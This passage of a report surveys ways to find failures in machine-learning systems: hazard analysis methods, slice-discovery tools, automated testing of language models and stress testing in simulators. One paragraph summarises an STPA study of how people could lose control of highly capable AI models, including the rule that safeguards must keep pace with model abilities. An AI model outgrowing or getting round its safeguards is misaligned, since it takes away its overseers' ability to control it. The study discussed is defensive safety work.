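Each row changes only one thing, while many corner cases need two or more conditions at once. Twelve questions can be combined into 66 pairs and 220 triples, which is more than most teams will discuss. *Fault tree analysis* handles combinations better because the team starts from the harm and works backwards. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train door, which can trap a passenger if the camera system misses the person and the door's pressure sensor also fails. A *minimal cut set* is a smallest set of events that together cause the harm. For the ranking model, "score too low" and "no nurse free to notice" might form one. Fault trees aren't complete either, since somebody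 has to think of each event before drawing it.

### Question sets and software for AI

*AI Blindspot* presents a deck of nine cards that Calderon, Taber and colleagues developed in 2019 during a programme run by the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. Four cards are for planning a system (purpose, representative data, abusability and privacy), three for building it (discrimination by proxy, explainability and optimisation criteria), and two for deploying it (generalisation error and the right to contest a decision). Each card has a short description, things to consider, a real case and a list of people to consult. A "joker" card stands for oversights that the others don't cover. The web version from the MIT Media Lab adds cards for oversight and consultation, and a fourth stage for monitoring.

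The oversights on the cards can lead to common or rare failures. The card on representative data describes a system that found 95% of melanomas, compared with 89% for doctors, but worked only on light skin. This counts as a blind spot here if many patients have darker skin and the tests leave them out. The card on generalisation error describes Facebook's software for removing videos of mass shootings, which missed footage from head-mounted cameras because the training videos showed the scene from a third person's view. This is a corner case because such videos are very rare.

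The cards are broader than guide words. A team with the card on representative data knows to look for missing groups but still has to work out which groups those are. Calderon and colleagues held feedback sessions with users, but the deck contains no figures on how many oversights it helps a team find.

Some researchers want language models to propose the harms. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, argues that this would let developers who know little about safety engineering do hazard analysis with little enough effort to fit their fast pace of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) has users document each loss, hazard and unsafe action in Python code, along with its links to the others, so that a colleague can trace a safety requirement back to the harm it should prevent.

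The quality of the proposals is harder to establish. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reports that most earlier studies relied on improvised prompts or gave the model an instruction without worked examples. Its own system looks up relevant documents before answering. One of its measures uses another language model to judge how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. This is a reasonable test of whether the system can reproduce what experts wrote, but an answer gets no credit for identifying a real hazard that the experts overlooked, which is what a team worried about blind spots would most want.

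*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool that itself uses a language model. The problems it lists include an unlogged call to the model, two parts of an analysis that silently come from different model versions, a report e-mailed with unresolved errors, and a system description doctored to influence the results. Fixing all of these will make the tool's output easier to trust and trace. To learn whether the tool finds more hazards than people do, the developer would have to have both analyse the same system and compare their lists, as hospital researchers have done with human teams.

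### Two teams, one clinic

Potts and colleagues ran the most informative of these comparisons at a London service whose pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group used SWIFT for two hours, and the other used a health-care version of FMEA for six hours, including a half-hour lunch. Both groups met on the same day and had the same facilitators and process map. Two researchers then compared the two groups' lists.

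| | SWIFT | Health-care FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

More than half of the risks on each list were missing from the other. The groups also differed on serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it considered worth further analysis. The SWIFT group fully identified none of these, partly identified five, and missed the other seven, including writing down the wrong dose.

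Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks with a method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist marks and releases some fish, then later checks what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the FMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, counting each partial match as half. If the FMEA group found the same share of all risks, the 72 risks it found would imply a total of about 195. Potts and colleagues used a formula that corrects for small samples and got 190. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither list.

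That estimate is very rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 37% runs from 26% to 49%, which alone would allow totals from about 150 to 280. The calculation also assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. Both groups probably named the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the two methods led the groups to different kinds of risk, the estimate would instead be too high.

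The study can't show which method is better. The FMEA group had three times as long, although it also had to score its risks. The SWIFT group listed about 30 risks an hour and the FMEA group about 13. The groups also had different members, and nobody ran the same method twice, so the disagreement may come from the people. Potts and colleagues consider SWIFT the less effective of the two, partly because its participants reported no new hazards. But in their own table of questionnaire answers, all five SWIFT participants said the workshop had identified hazards they didn't know of, as did four of the five in the FMEA group.

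Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key source of danger, but it hardly appeared on either group's list. The process map covered only the steps the clinic controlled. Someone in the FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the group left this off its final list because it didn't fit the structure. A structured method can therefore lose a risk that an open discussion would have kept. In the emergency department, a map that begins when the nurse enters the vital signs would leave out the risk that a patient can't explain the complaint to the receptionist.

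### How consistent FMEA is

A 2009 study by Shebl and colleagues better separates the effect of the people from that of the method, because two teams used FMEA on the same process. According to Potts and colleagues, the teams mapped the process similarly but had few failures in common, and they gave those failures different severity scores. Much of the disagreement at the warfarin clinic could therefore have arisen even if both groups had used the same method.

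Shebl and colleagues then compared the failures listed by two such teams with reported incidents. Fourteen staff from two English hospitals had analysed how their wards used two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant reports from three years. Thirteen described a type of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which the teams had not listed even though their members worked with these drugs.

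The teams' estimates of how often each failure happened had little relation to the number of reports. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may still be right, because staff don't report every error and may report a missed dose more readily than a slightly late one. But a developer who needs to know whether a failure is rare or common shouldn't rely on such estimates.

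Individual scores vary even more. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 possible failures in treating lung cancer. For half of these failures, the scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. The staff then met and agreed on final scores, but their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

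The scores only put failures in order, so multiplying them causes a further problem. In the scale that Shebl and colleagues describe, a probability of 5 stands for one failure in six months and a 9 for one every three to four days. The second is about fifty times as frequent, but its score is only 1.8 times as high. The risk priority number therefore greatly understates how much more harm a common failure does than a rare one of the same severity. It can also be the same for a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster. If detectability is 8, for example, severity 3 with probability 8 and severity 8 with probability 3 both give 192. A team that wants to compare corner cases with blind spots would do better to estimate frequency in cases per year, even roughly.

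Teams still use FMEA, which *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found in 48 of 62 studies. Lack of time is the usual obstacle. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff of a children's hospital proposed 19 topics over six months, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants had no time. A busy team may have time to finish only a quicker method, and SWIFT can produce a long list of risks. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety* describes a study of surgical care in which SWIFT groups identified 102 risks. The top 20 recommendations were judged to cover about 75% of the total estimated risk, which excludes any risk the groups didn't think of.

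### The 30% claim for premortems

In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Klein's 2007 article cited this experiment and popularised the claim that imagining a failure has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could all have been useless.

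Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five approaches, to study how the approaches affected confidence in the plan. By Collins's account, the premortem lowered the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. That is useful if a team is too sure of its plan. However, lower confidence doesn't mean that the students found the plan's real faults, and a premortem would presumably lower confidence in a good plan too.

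An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) comes closer to testing what developers need. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unforeseen problems had occurred. A panel judged the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams, and they more often identified the problems that the original project had missed. This is good evidence that premortems help find rare, serious failures, but it comes from one scenario and about twenty teams.

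Premortems may also direct attention to the wrong causes. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that they reduced overconfidence but led people to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. The developers of the ranking model might write "an unusual flu season" and leave out "we never tested it on patients over 80". If the same happens in machine learning teams, they would name corner cases more often than blind spots, since a blind spot usually reflects a choice the team made.

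Listing reasons for failure also doesn't change a plan by itself. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams as they built video games over a year. The teams found 17.8 reasons for failure on average, and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Excessive complexity was one of the main worries, yet few teams scaled their designs back.

### Use on machine learning systems

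Studies of these methods on machine learning have mostly tested whether they can be applied at all. Rismani and colleagues carried out STPA on three systems: a Dutch model that warns of blood poisoning in premature infants, a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. The steps could be applied with some changes. In the infant-warning case, the control diagram has to show the model as a controller if the hospital requires doctors to use it, because its alerts then constrain what doctors do, even though a doctor makes the final decision. Rismani and colleagues also found a source of loss that engineers seldom see in systems with fixed abilities. Developers may retrain a model, or users may find new uses for it, faster than anybody updates the safeguards.

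One researcher led all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. No second team repeated the work, and there was no record of later failures to compare the hazards with. The study shows that STPA can produce plausible hazards for a machine learning system, but not what share of the real hazards it finds. The analysis took considerable preparation, including eight months of monthly meetings with two researchers in the insulin case.

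An earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), reports interviews at six companies with 30 practitioners whose jobs involved the ethical risks of machine learning. They welcomed the structure of FMEA and STPA. Several doubted that either would work for a general-purpose model, which has no single process to map, and one said it was very difficult to get colleagues to write down a model of the entire system. Another thought companies would have to hire a new type of person. These were first impressions, since the interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes and discussed it for ten.

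Researchers have since applied STPA to the most capable AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which cites Mylius (2025) and Barrett and colleagues (2026) as other examples, examines how people could lose control of such a system. It identifies eight hazards and inverts each one to get a rule. One rule is that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual abilities at all times. If the model's abilities exceed the safeguards, the people and software around it must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Rismani and colleagues found the same danger in retraining and new uses. Such a rule helps only if someone can measure the model's abilities in time, and STPA does not provide a way to measure them.

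### Failures that nobody thinks of

A common objection to all these methods is that a team can list only the failures it can imagine, but the omitted antibiotic doses suggest that teams can also forget failures they know about. Every nurse knows that patients sometimes miss a dose, but nobody listed it. A guide word would probably have helped, because applying "no" to "the nurse gives the dose" gives the missing failure. None of the studies above compared guide words with open discussion, so how often they help in this way is unknown.

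Guide words can't make up for a step that is missing from the map, such as the clinic's communication with family doctors. They also work less well for groups of people than for steps in a process. For a speech service, "other than" raises the question of what happens with speakers other than those in the training data, but somebody still has to name the missing accent before a developer can collect recordings of it.

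Outsiders can supply some of these names. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 staff who had not taken part in the antibiotic analysis to comment on it. Getting responses was difficult, but one of the three consultants who replied noticed that the analysis left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies. At the radiotherapy centre, the facilitator drew up the first list of 34 failures alone, and the full team then removed two and added four.

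Old incident reports can reveal failures without relying on anyone's imagination. A new model for ranking patients has no incident reports before launch, but there may be reports from when nurses ranked patients without it, or from earlier software. If the team sorts those reports by type and compares them with its list, each unmatched type is a failure that the discussion missed. Shebl and colleagues needed only 22 reports to find the omitted doses. These reports don't cover mistakes that only the new model makes, and they probably won't include a failure that happens once in ten years.

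## Experiments on finding groups of inputs where a model fails

Once developers have run a model on labelled test data, they can use software to search its errors for groups of inputs that nobody has named. Researchers call this *slice discovery*. It differs from a what-if discussion, where somebody has to name a group before the team can check how the model does on it.

Searching for groups where a model fails is most useful for photographs, recordings and text, which rarely come with a label for every feature that matters. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the example of models that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the models had learned to look for the drain. They frequently made errors on X-rays without one, where a missed diagnosis could be fatal. If the X-rays aren't labelled for drains, a developer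 can't directly compute the accuracy with and without them.

### How the software finds a group

Suppose that a model detects birds in photographs, and that most of the birds in its training data were in front of the sky. The model now reports birds in pictures of empty skies. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, would look for this fault in roughly the same way:

1. **Represent each photograph as a vector.** A vector is a list of numbers, and similar photographs get similar lists. PlaneSpot, the tool from Plumb and colleagues, takes the vector from inside the model under test. Domino uses a separate model, such as CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions and can turn both pictures and phrases into vectors of the same kind.
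2. **Reduce the dimensions.** PlaneSpot compresses each vector to two numbers, because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions. Domino keeps 128, and some tools skip this step.
3. **Cluster by similarity and error.** PlaneSpot adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct answer. Photographs end up in the same cluster if they look alike and the model is about equally sure of them.
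4. **Rank the clusters.** PlaneSpot multiplies each cluster's error rate by its number of errors.
5. **Describe them.** Usually a person looks at the photographs and says what they have in common. Domino can also suggest a phrase. It averages the vectors in the cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, here "no bird". What remains is whatever distinguishes these pictures from other pictures without birds. Domino then picks the phrase whose vector matches it best, ideally "sky".

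Domino's clustering has a setting, γ, for how much the errors count compared with appearance. The tool judges how well a photograph fits a cluster j by multiplying four factors:

P(j) · P(vector | j) · P(label | j)^γ · P(answer | j)^γ

The four factors are the cluster's share of all photographs, how well the vector fits the cluster, how common the photograph's true label is there, and how common the model's answer is there. Suppose two clusters, A and B, differ only in the last factor for a given photograph. The model answered "bird", which is its answer for 80% of cluster A and 20% of cluster B. With γ = 1, the photograph is four times as likely to belong to A as to B, and with γ = 2, sixteen times. With γ = 0, it is equally likely to belong to either, so the clusters would reflect only appearance. If γ is too high, the photographs in a cluster may have nothing in common except an error.

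Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known failing group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the failures in three ways. Some groups were rare in the training data, making up 1% to 10% of their class. Others went against a misleading correlation, such as the one between birds and sky, and the rest had wrong labels on some of their training examples. Domino identified the failing group in 36% of the combinations, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare groups in photographs, the first phrase Domino gave to describe the group was its name or a synonym 35% of the time.

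A much simpler method that only sorts examples by true label and the model's answer beat Domino's clustering on the misleading correlations in photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that a tool like theirs could give developers a false sense of security, and that developers still need ordinary tests on representative data.

### SpotCheck

If a tool returns a group that the researchers did not expect, they can't easily tell whether it is a false alarm or a real failure they had overlooked. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to remove this ambiguity. It generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in features such as size, colour and texture, and trains a model to detect whether a picture contains a square. To plant a failure, SpotCheck gives the wrong label to every training picture in a chosen group, such as those with a blue striped square and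 orange text on a speckled background, but keeps the test labels correct. The resulting models were about 99% accurate outside the planted groups and close to 0% accurate inside them, so Plumb and colleagues could be confident they knew every failing group.

They ran four tools on 100 such set-ups, each with one to three planted groups, and let each tool suggest up to ten groups. A suggested group belonged to a planted group if at least 80% of its pictures came from the planted group. A planted group counted as discovered if the suggestions belonging to it together covered at least 80% of its pictures. A tool could therefore discover a group by returning its two halves separately. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted groups discovered, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of suggestions that belong to no planted group.

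Plumb and colleagues then repeated the test on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The models had to detect whether a picture contained an animal, and the planted groups were sets such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Because this test was harder, they set both thresholds at only 50%.

| Tool | Discovery rate, synthetic pictures | False discovery rate, synthetic pictures | Discovery rate, COCO photographs |
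|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Even the best tool missed about half of the planted groups in real photographs. The false discovery rates leave out set-ups in which a tool discovered nothing, so they are less reassuring than they look. COCO has no false discovery rate because a model trained on real photographs probably also fails on groups that nobody planted.

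All four tools did worse when a model had more failing groups. On synthetic pictures, a large share of the tools' errors came from merging several planted groups into one suggestion. Earlier evaluations had mostly used models with a single failing group, which probably made the tools look better than they are. Plumb and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which repairing one failing group often made the model worse on others, so a team that finds and fixes only one of three failing groups may make the model worse on the other two.

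All four tools also had more trouble with narrower groups on COCO, and all but Spotlight did on synthetic pictures. Most of SpotCheck's features take one of two values at random, so each feature added to a group's definition roughly halves the number of pictures that fit it. A group defined by seven features is about a quarter the size of one defined by five.

### What this means for rare groups

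In the earlier speech-to-text example, only 50 of the 10,000 test recordings had the accent, so the group is easy to miss. About 15 of the 50 contained an important error. PlaneSpot's ranking would give these 50 recordings a score of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, while a typical cluster of 1,000 other recordings, with an error rate of 3%, would score 0.03 × 30 = 0.9. The accent would be near the top of the list if the tool put it in its own cluster.

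If the tool instead grouped the recordings with the accent with 450 others, the cluster would have an error rate of 5.7% and a score of about 1.6. A developer who listened to it would mostly hear speakers without the accent and might well overlook the problem.

No such tool can find the fault with the rare drug and the alarm, because the test set probably contains no example of it, and one example wouldn't make a cluster. Slice discovery is a way to look for blind spots, but only in groups that the test data contain.

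### The trap of the 90% accurate group

A tool that looks for errors can also make a model seem worse than it is. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. If there are 1,000 such pictures, the model gets 100 wrong, and a tool could return exactly those 100. They look alike and are easy to describe, so someone who saw only them would naturally conclude that the model can't recognise zebras with people, even though it got the other 900 right.

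The output of a slice discovery tool is therefore only a hypothesis until the developers have tested it on fresh examples.

Acting on a wrong hypothesis about where a model fails can be expensive. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car company that concludes its model misses stop signs in snow. The company might send cars to snowy regions to collect more data, or delay its launch there. If the model does just as well in snow, the company has wasted the effort, and the extra training could make the model worse elsewhere.

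### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Johnson and colleagues tested how often people form correct hypotheses about a model's failures when they use Domino and PlaneSpot. They trained a model to detect objects in COCO photographs and planted no failures, so any failing groups were natural. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs that all contained the same object, such as an airplane or broccoli, and saw which ones the model had got wrong. For each group, they wrote down where they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the model's errors, and the students did not know which.

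The researchers checked each hypothesis by searching the dataset for photographs that fitted the description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the student's description, out of 20 |
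|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students found the groups from both tools easier to describe than random errors, but about half of the hypotheses they formed from PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of the photographs in a group fitted the description. When at least 15 of the 20 did, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. One possible explanation is that a tool can pick out 20 very similar errors from a group on which the model mostly succeeds. Earlier studies had often judged a tool by whether people could describe its groups, which these results suggest is a poor measure.

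The students also disagreed with each other. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the two tools. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. A team could use this disagreement by having several people describe each group and then testing all of their hypotheses.

The study was small, and the students looked at everyday objects. A radiologist reading X-rays might notice patterns that a student would miss, or might be quicker to see a familiar disease in a meaningless cluster. The 20-point threshold was also strict, because a hypothesis with a real gap of 15 points counted as wrong. Domino still significantly beat random errors at the other thresholds Johnson and colleagues tried.

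### Newer tools for images

Some of the newer tools try to produce neater groups. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each example in a dataset to its nearest neighbours, the examples with the most similar vectors. They define the *manifold compactness* of a group as the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. A group of 100 photographs with 800 links among them has a compactness of 8. Their tool, MCSD, chooses a group that is both compact and full of errors by maximising

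Σ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σ Σ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how strongly example i belongs to the group, and lᵢ is the model's loss on that example. qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compactness counts. A limit on the sum of the weights stops the tool from selecting the whole dataset. Since the formula needs only the loss, MCSD also works for tasks other than classification.

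MCSD did better than Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on a public set of 886 planted failures derived from the Domino experiments. For groups that were rare in training, 61% of the top ten pictures it returned belonged to the planted group, compared with 53% for Domino and 18% for PlaneSpot. MCSD also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence of quality because compactness is part of what it maximises.

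Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD on models without planted failures. For a model that detects objects in driving scenes, the group MCSD returned for pedestrians had an average precision (a standard score for detectors) of 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. A sample of the group's photographs contained only night scenes. Night scenes are a plausible blind spot, but this is still a hypothesis like those Johnson and colleagues tested. To confirm it, a developer would have to score the detector on night photographs in general.

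*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) is designed to describe each group in a way that reflects the cause of the errors. It requires a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size and the background, and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes the predicted concepts one at a time to find which most influence the answer. It then clusters the model's errors by these concepts and names the concepts that best characterise each cluster.

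In one cluster, the model mistook land birds for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. In other clusters, the model predicted every concept correctly and still gave the wrong answer, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. For example, it misclassified men with blond hair and no big nose, a combination found in about 1.5% of men and 22% of women. Developers can address the first kind of failure by improving how the model recognises size, and the second by collecting more pictures of the rare combination. At 1.5%, that combination is far more common than most of the corner cases discussed so far.

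CB-SLICE matched or beat Domino and four other methods on four datasets with known failures. On the bird pictures, 78% or 83% of its top ten examples came from the right group, depending on how the model was trained, compared with 72% and 62% for Domino. But the test favoured CB-SLICE, because the known failures involved features, such as the background of a bird picture, that Konforti and colleagues had included among the model's concepts. They acknowledge that the tool may do worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. A developer with a real blind spot may well have left out the relevant concept.

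CB-SLICE also clusters only the errors, so its groups can't show how often the model fails on similar inputs. Land birds on water are a known failing group in the bird data, yet the model classified about 80% of them correctly.

### From hunting for errors to testing language models

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more if the classifier was confident in its wrong answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues made the search for confident errors more systematic by grouping inputs with similar features and confidence scores. A person labels a few inputs from each group, and the method then concentrates on the groups that have yielded the most errors while occasionally trying the others.

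CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, applies ideas from software testing to language programs. Developers list what a program should be able to do, such as understand negation, and write tests for each ability. Some tests change a detail that should not affect the output, such as the waiter's name when the program rates how positive a restaurant review is. AdaTest, by Ribeiro and Lundberg, speeds up test writing. A language model proposes new tests similar to those that have come closest to exposing a fault, and a person decides which ones are valid and where to look next.

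More recent tools automate most of the person's part. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, have one language model write questions for another, starting from existing tests. The question writer can search the web and run code to check the correct answers, because a wrong answer key would make a correct reply look like a failure. The tool either looks for new topics or writes variations on a question it has already asked. To decide which question to build on, it gives each candidate the score

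p + β √(log N / n)

where p is the share of its previous variations that the model got wrong, n is the number of variations so far, N is the number of visits to the question above it in the search tree, and β sets how much the tool favours questions it has rarely tried. Suppose that N is 12 and β is 0.5. Question A has had ten variations and six failures, which gives 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. Question B has had two variations and one failure, which gives 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The tool builds on B, even though A has the higher failure rate, because two variations reveal little about B.

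ProbeLLM then groups the failures by both the question and the kind of mistake. To describe a group, it compares failures at the group's edge with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. This should make the description less likely to be too broad, which is one mistake people make with Domino and PlaneSpot.

In searches that started from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 38% of the questions wrong and GPT-4o mini 65%. These figures do not measure how often either model fails in ordinary use, because the searches deliberately looked for faults.

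*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses existing test results to find a model's weaknesses. A language model describes the skill that each test question requires, and the tool arranges these skills in a tree, with broad skills such as algebra above narrower ones. It then looks for skills on which the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. If the tested model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic arithmetic within it, the tool moves down the tree to find the narrower weakness. In one example, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

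Testing so many skills will produce some false alarms. If a tree had 400 skills and the model's true accuracy on each were exactly at the threshold, a test at the 5% level would flag about 20 of them by chance. EvalTree reduces this number by also requiring the larger sub-skills to fail the test, but it does not formally correct for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues leave the user to choose a threshold that allows for these false alarms.

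EvalTree also tested whether the weaknesses it found were useful for improving a model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, training data aimed at those weaknesses raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general. This is better evidence that the weaknesses are real than a plausible description would be, since training on imaginary weaknesses would be unlikely to help so much. But EvalTree can find only weaknesses in skills that the existing test covers.

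A person can also help while the tool is still searching. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect toxic comments. Their software picks out errors that may belong to the same group, and a person checks whether they do. On several groups, the best methods selected the examples the software was least sure about for labelling, and reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available group-membership labels. People had defined these groups in advance, so the experiment shows that the approach saves labour but not that it finds groups nobody had thought of.

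### Planted and natural failures

Researchers plant failures so they can count how many a tool has missed. Johnson and colleagues could check each hypothesis about natural failures, but they couldn't count the failing groups that neither tool had returned. With planted failures, researchers can also vary one thing at a time. Failing groups were harder to discover when there were more of them and when they were narrower, in both synthetic pictures and photographs, so the same is probably true of many natural failures.

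The discovery rates are less likely to carry over to natural failures. In SpotCheck, accuracy fell from 99% outside a planted group to almost zero inside it. Natural gaps are often much smaller, such as the drop from 97% to 70% for the accent, and so harder to detect. Plumb and colleagues also used wrong labels to plant their failures, and they say it is an open question whether such failures differ from natural ones. To learn a wrong answer for zebras, a model may have to represent them as a distinct group, which would make them easy to find. It may not need to do this if it fails because it has seen too few zebras.

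Eyuboglu and colleagues found some evidence that the cause of a failure affects how well the failing model's own vectors work for finding the group of inputs it fails on. On photographs, these vectors were nearly 15 percentage points worse than vectors from outside models. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned a misleading correlation, presumably because it then has to represent the misleading feature.

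Researchers also can't plant a failure in a group unless they have labels for it. COCO has labels for zebras and people but not for the texture of an object, so Plumb and colleagues could not test texture on photographs. Real blind spots often involve features that nobody has labelled, and these experiments provide little evidence about those. Models also don't always learn the failures planted in them. On COCO, only 65 of 90 models learned all the failures intended for them, and models were less likely to learn the narrow ones when there were several. Plumb and colleagues left out the other 25, which may have favoured tools that are good at finding broad groups.

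The ranking of the tools changes from one experiment to the next. PlaneSpot did best on Plumb and colleagues' planted failures and worst on those that Yu and colleagues used. On natural failures in COCO, people formed correct hypotheses more often with Domino. A developer therefore has little basis for choosing one tool over another and would do better to run several, then test each hypothesis on fresh data. If no tool returns a failing group, the developer still can't conclude that none exists, because the best discovery rate on photographs was 48% even for planted failures.

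## Experiments on finding and forecasting rare failures

Slice discovery works only on inputs developers already have, and a fault that appears once in a million runs will usually be missing from their test data. To look for such faults, developers have to produce new inputs, normally in a simulator or with a language model. They may want a single example of the failure so they can fix it, or an estimate of how often it will happen so they can decide whether to launch.

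*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes exploring what rare outputs look like from estimating how probable they are. As with hand-made test cases, the share of search attempts that make the system fail reflects how good the search is, not how often the system will fail in live use.

### Searching for a single failure

The most direct way to search for failures is optimisation, in which a program repeatedly changes the input and keeps the changes that make the system do worse. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* reports an experiment on software that had learned to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes and was, on average, about as good at it as people. The researchers optimised the structure of the mazes and found surprisingly simple ones in which the software never reached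 the goal.

Optimisation needs feedback, and a system that almost never fails provides very little. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that, for language models, the ideal guide would give the probability, at each moment of a run, that the run will end in failure. But at the start of the run, that probability is the overall failure rate, which is not yet known. A program could try to learn the probability from examples, but if one run in a million fails, a million runs will yield about one example.

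*Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first applied to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, gets around this by giving credit for near misses. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise and the movements of other traffic, while the system under test responds as usual. A typical score for each run is

(bonus if the system fails) − (distance from failure if it doesn't) + Σ log p(disturbance)

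The sum Σ runs over all the disturbances in the run, and p is the probability of each one in normal operation. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the program loses points for using unlikely disturbances. Suppose a car crashes if three independent one-in-100 disturbances coincide, and also if a sensor develops a one-in-a-billion fault. The three disturbances together have a probability of one in a million, so they would score higher than the sensor fault. The program returns the most likely failure it could find, which is a sensible one to repair first. The probability of that failure is not the overall failure rate, because thousands of other sequences may also end in a crash.

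Another solution is to discard the uneventful data. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make a simulated self-driving car crash by controlling the eight nearest cars. Each of these cars chose from 33 actions every tenth of a second. The network got 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. It made no progress when trained on all the data, but it learned to cause crashes when trained only on the 0.7% of moments at which a crash was a real possibility. The score did not penalise improbable behaviour, so some of the crashes may need manoeuvres that real drivers almost never make.

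Testers can also learn where a system might fail from weaker versions of it, which fail more often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used such versions to train a program to identify dangerous situations, then tested the finished system in those situations. They reported that, in simulated driving and control of a simulated humanoid, this found failures several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, which can miss them entirely. The method could still miss a failure that only the finished system has.

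In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) used human drivers to find corner cases for an image-recognition network. Two people shared the controls of a simulated car. One saw only the network's output, and the other saw the normal view and took over when the situation became dangerous. The researchers had deliberately stopped training the network early, so the second driver had to step in every 3.34 km on average. They collected 50 corner cases this way and used them to replace some of the ordinary training scenes for a new network.

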